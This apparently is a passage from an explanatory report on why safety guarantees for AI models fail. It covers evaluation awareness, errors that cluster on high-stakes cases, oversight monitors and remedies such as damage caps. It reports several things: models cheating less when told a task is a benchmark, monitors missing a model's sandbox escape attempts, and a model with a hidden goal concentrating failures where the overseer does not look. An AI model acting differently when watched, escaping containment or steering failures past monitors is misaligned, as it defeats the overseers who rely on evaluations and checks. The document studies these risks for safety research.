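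These rates were measured on one set of questions, and nothing guarantees similar rates on another. A PQ learner's error limit, by contrast, holds for any test distribution Q. A language model produces "I don't know" with the same network that produces its answers, so a shift or a hostile prompt can affect its abstentions too. SelectiveNet, an image classifier that learned from training data alone when to abstain, failed in this way when test inputs repeated its errors.

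Formal abstention has the opposite weakness, since a learner that answers only when certain would decline almost every prompt if its concept class were as broad as a large network's.

### When a model can recognise a test

Developers evaluate a model before release and assume that it will behave similarly in use. If the model can distinguish evaluation from real use, it may behave well in evaluations and badly elsewhere. The evaluation inputs are then drawn from P and the inputs in real use from Q, so a low error rate on P does not limit the error rate on Q, no matter how many evaluations of the same kind the developer runs.

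Recent models often raise the possibility in their reasoning that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

This figure alone does not show that the evaluation was misleading, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. How often the model suspects a test in real use also matters. Suppose it suspects one in 96% of evaluations but only 10% of real tasks, and misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, in half of those cases. It would misbehave in 2% of evaluations and 45% of real tasks. If it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks too, both rates would be 2%.

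*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. If a model is invariant, its awareness of a test doesn't make the results misleading. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits to see whether awareness affected its behaviour. Awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

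*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such an effect directly in a small experiment. On a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, showed a much smaller drop, from 57% to 53%. The added sentence does not change which action is right, so an invariant model would have cheated equally often with and without it. The experiment tested only one sentence on one task, and its author calls the result tentative.

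Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence when a model suspects a test, but bad behaviour is still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### Where the remaining errors fall

Even a guarantee that held in real use might not be enough. Guarantees in learning theory typically cover correct behaviour in all but a fraction ε of cases. AISI gives the example of prover-estimator debate, a proposed training method in which one AI system defends an answer and another estimates how likely each part of the defence is to be true. The analysis of this method guarantees a property such as honesty in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. In high-stakes use, a single failure could cause great harm, and the guarantee does not limit which cases fail.

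Suppose the error rate ε is 0.1%, and an error would cause $1 of damage in 99.9% of cases and $1 million in the other 0.1%. If errors fall at random, the average damage per case is about $1. If they fall only on the dangerous cases, it is $1,000, although the error rate is the same.

An attacker can cause this by searching for inputs on which the model fails. A model with a hidden goal could cause it without an attacker. It would fail only on the few inputs where failing serves its goal, so it would pass nearly every random check.

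Testing alone can't make ε small enough to remove the problem. For an agent to take a million high-stakes actions with at most a 5% chance of any failure, ε would have to be about 1 in 20 million. To establish that with 95% confidence, testers would need about 60 million independent trials without a failure, drawn from the same distribution as real use.

### Proposals for the remaining cases

AISI lists several lines of research, most of them still open. One is to apply online training, in which a model keeps learning from feedback during use, to actions an agent has proposed but not yet taken. An overseer would check each proposed action, and only approved actions would go ahead. A mistake could then become a training example before it did any damage.

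Relying on an overseer works only if it catches the mistakes that matter. If it missed 1% of them at random, a failure rate of 0.1% would fall to 0.001%. But a model that can predict what the overseer misses could concentrate its failures there, and more of them would get through. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests with the weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts. For earlier models, the figure was below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off.

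Another proposal lets a model abstain on unsafe or uncertain cases while still bounding its regret, the amount by which it does worse than the best available policy. But when the model abstains on difficult cases, it gives no answers for the training process to correct. AISI therefore asks for methods that also ensure the overseer learns as much as possible.

A developer might instead find the dangerous cases before deployment. "Eliciting bad contexts" means using information inside a model to construct situations in which it would behave badly. Training on these situations would bring P closer to Q. It is not known when such situations can be constructed, and AISI suggests starting with simple mathematical models of a network. Latent adversarial training is a related approach that alters the network's internal features instead of its input, so developers do not have to find a prompt that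 triggers each failure.

Limiting what a system can do would help even if nobody could predict its errors. In the example above, capping the damage from any one action at $1,000 would limit the average damage to $1 per case, whichever cases the system got wrong. A fixed maximum dose on a drug pump works the same way. AISI asks for theorems that connect an attacker's power to the worst possible harm, which could range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to 100 times the right dose of a drug.

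Such caps are harder to set when an action cannot be undone. Ordinary regret bounds allow a learner to try an action, see that it is bad and avoid it afterwards. This fails if the action is a trap, meaning it leads to a state from which the learner can't recover. If a trapped learner loses one unit at every later step, a single mistake at the start loses it a million units over a million steps. AISI asks whether an algorithm can keep shrinking its average regret per step towards zero even when the environment contains traps and doesn't exactly match any of the learner's hypotheses. It suggests password-guessing games as the standard test.
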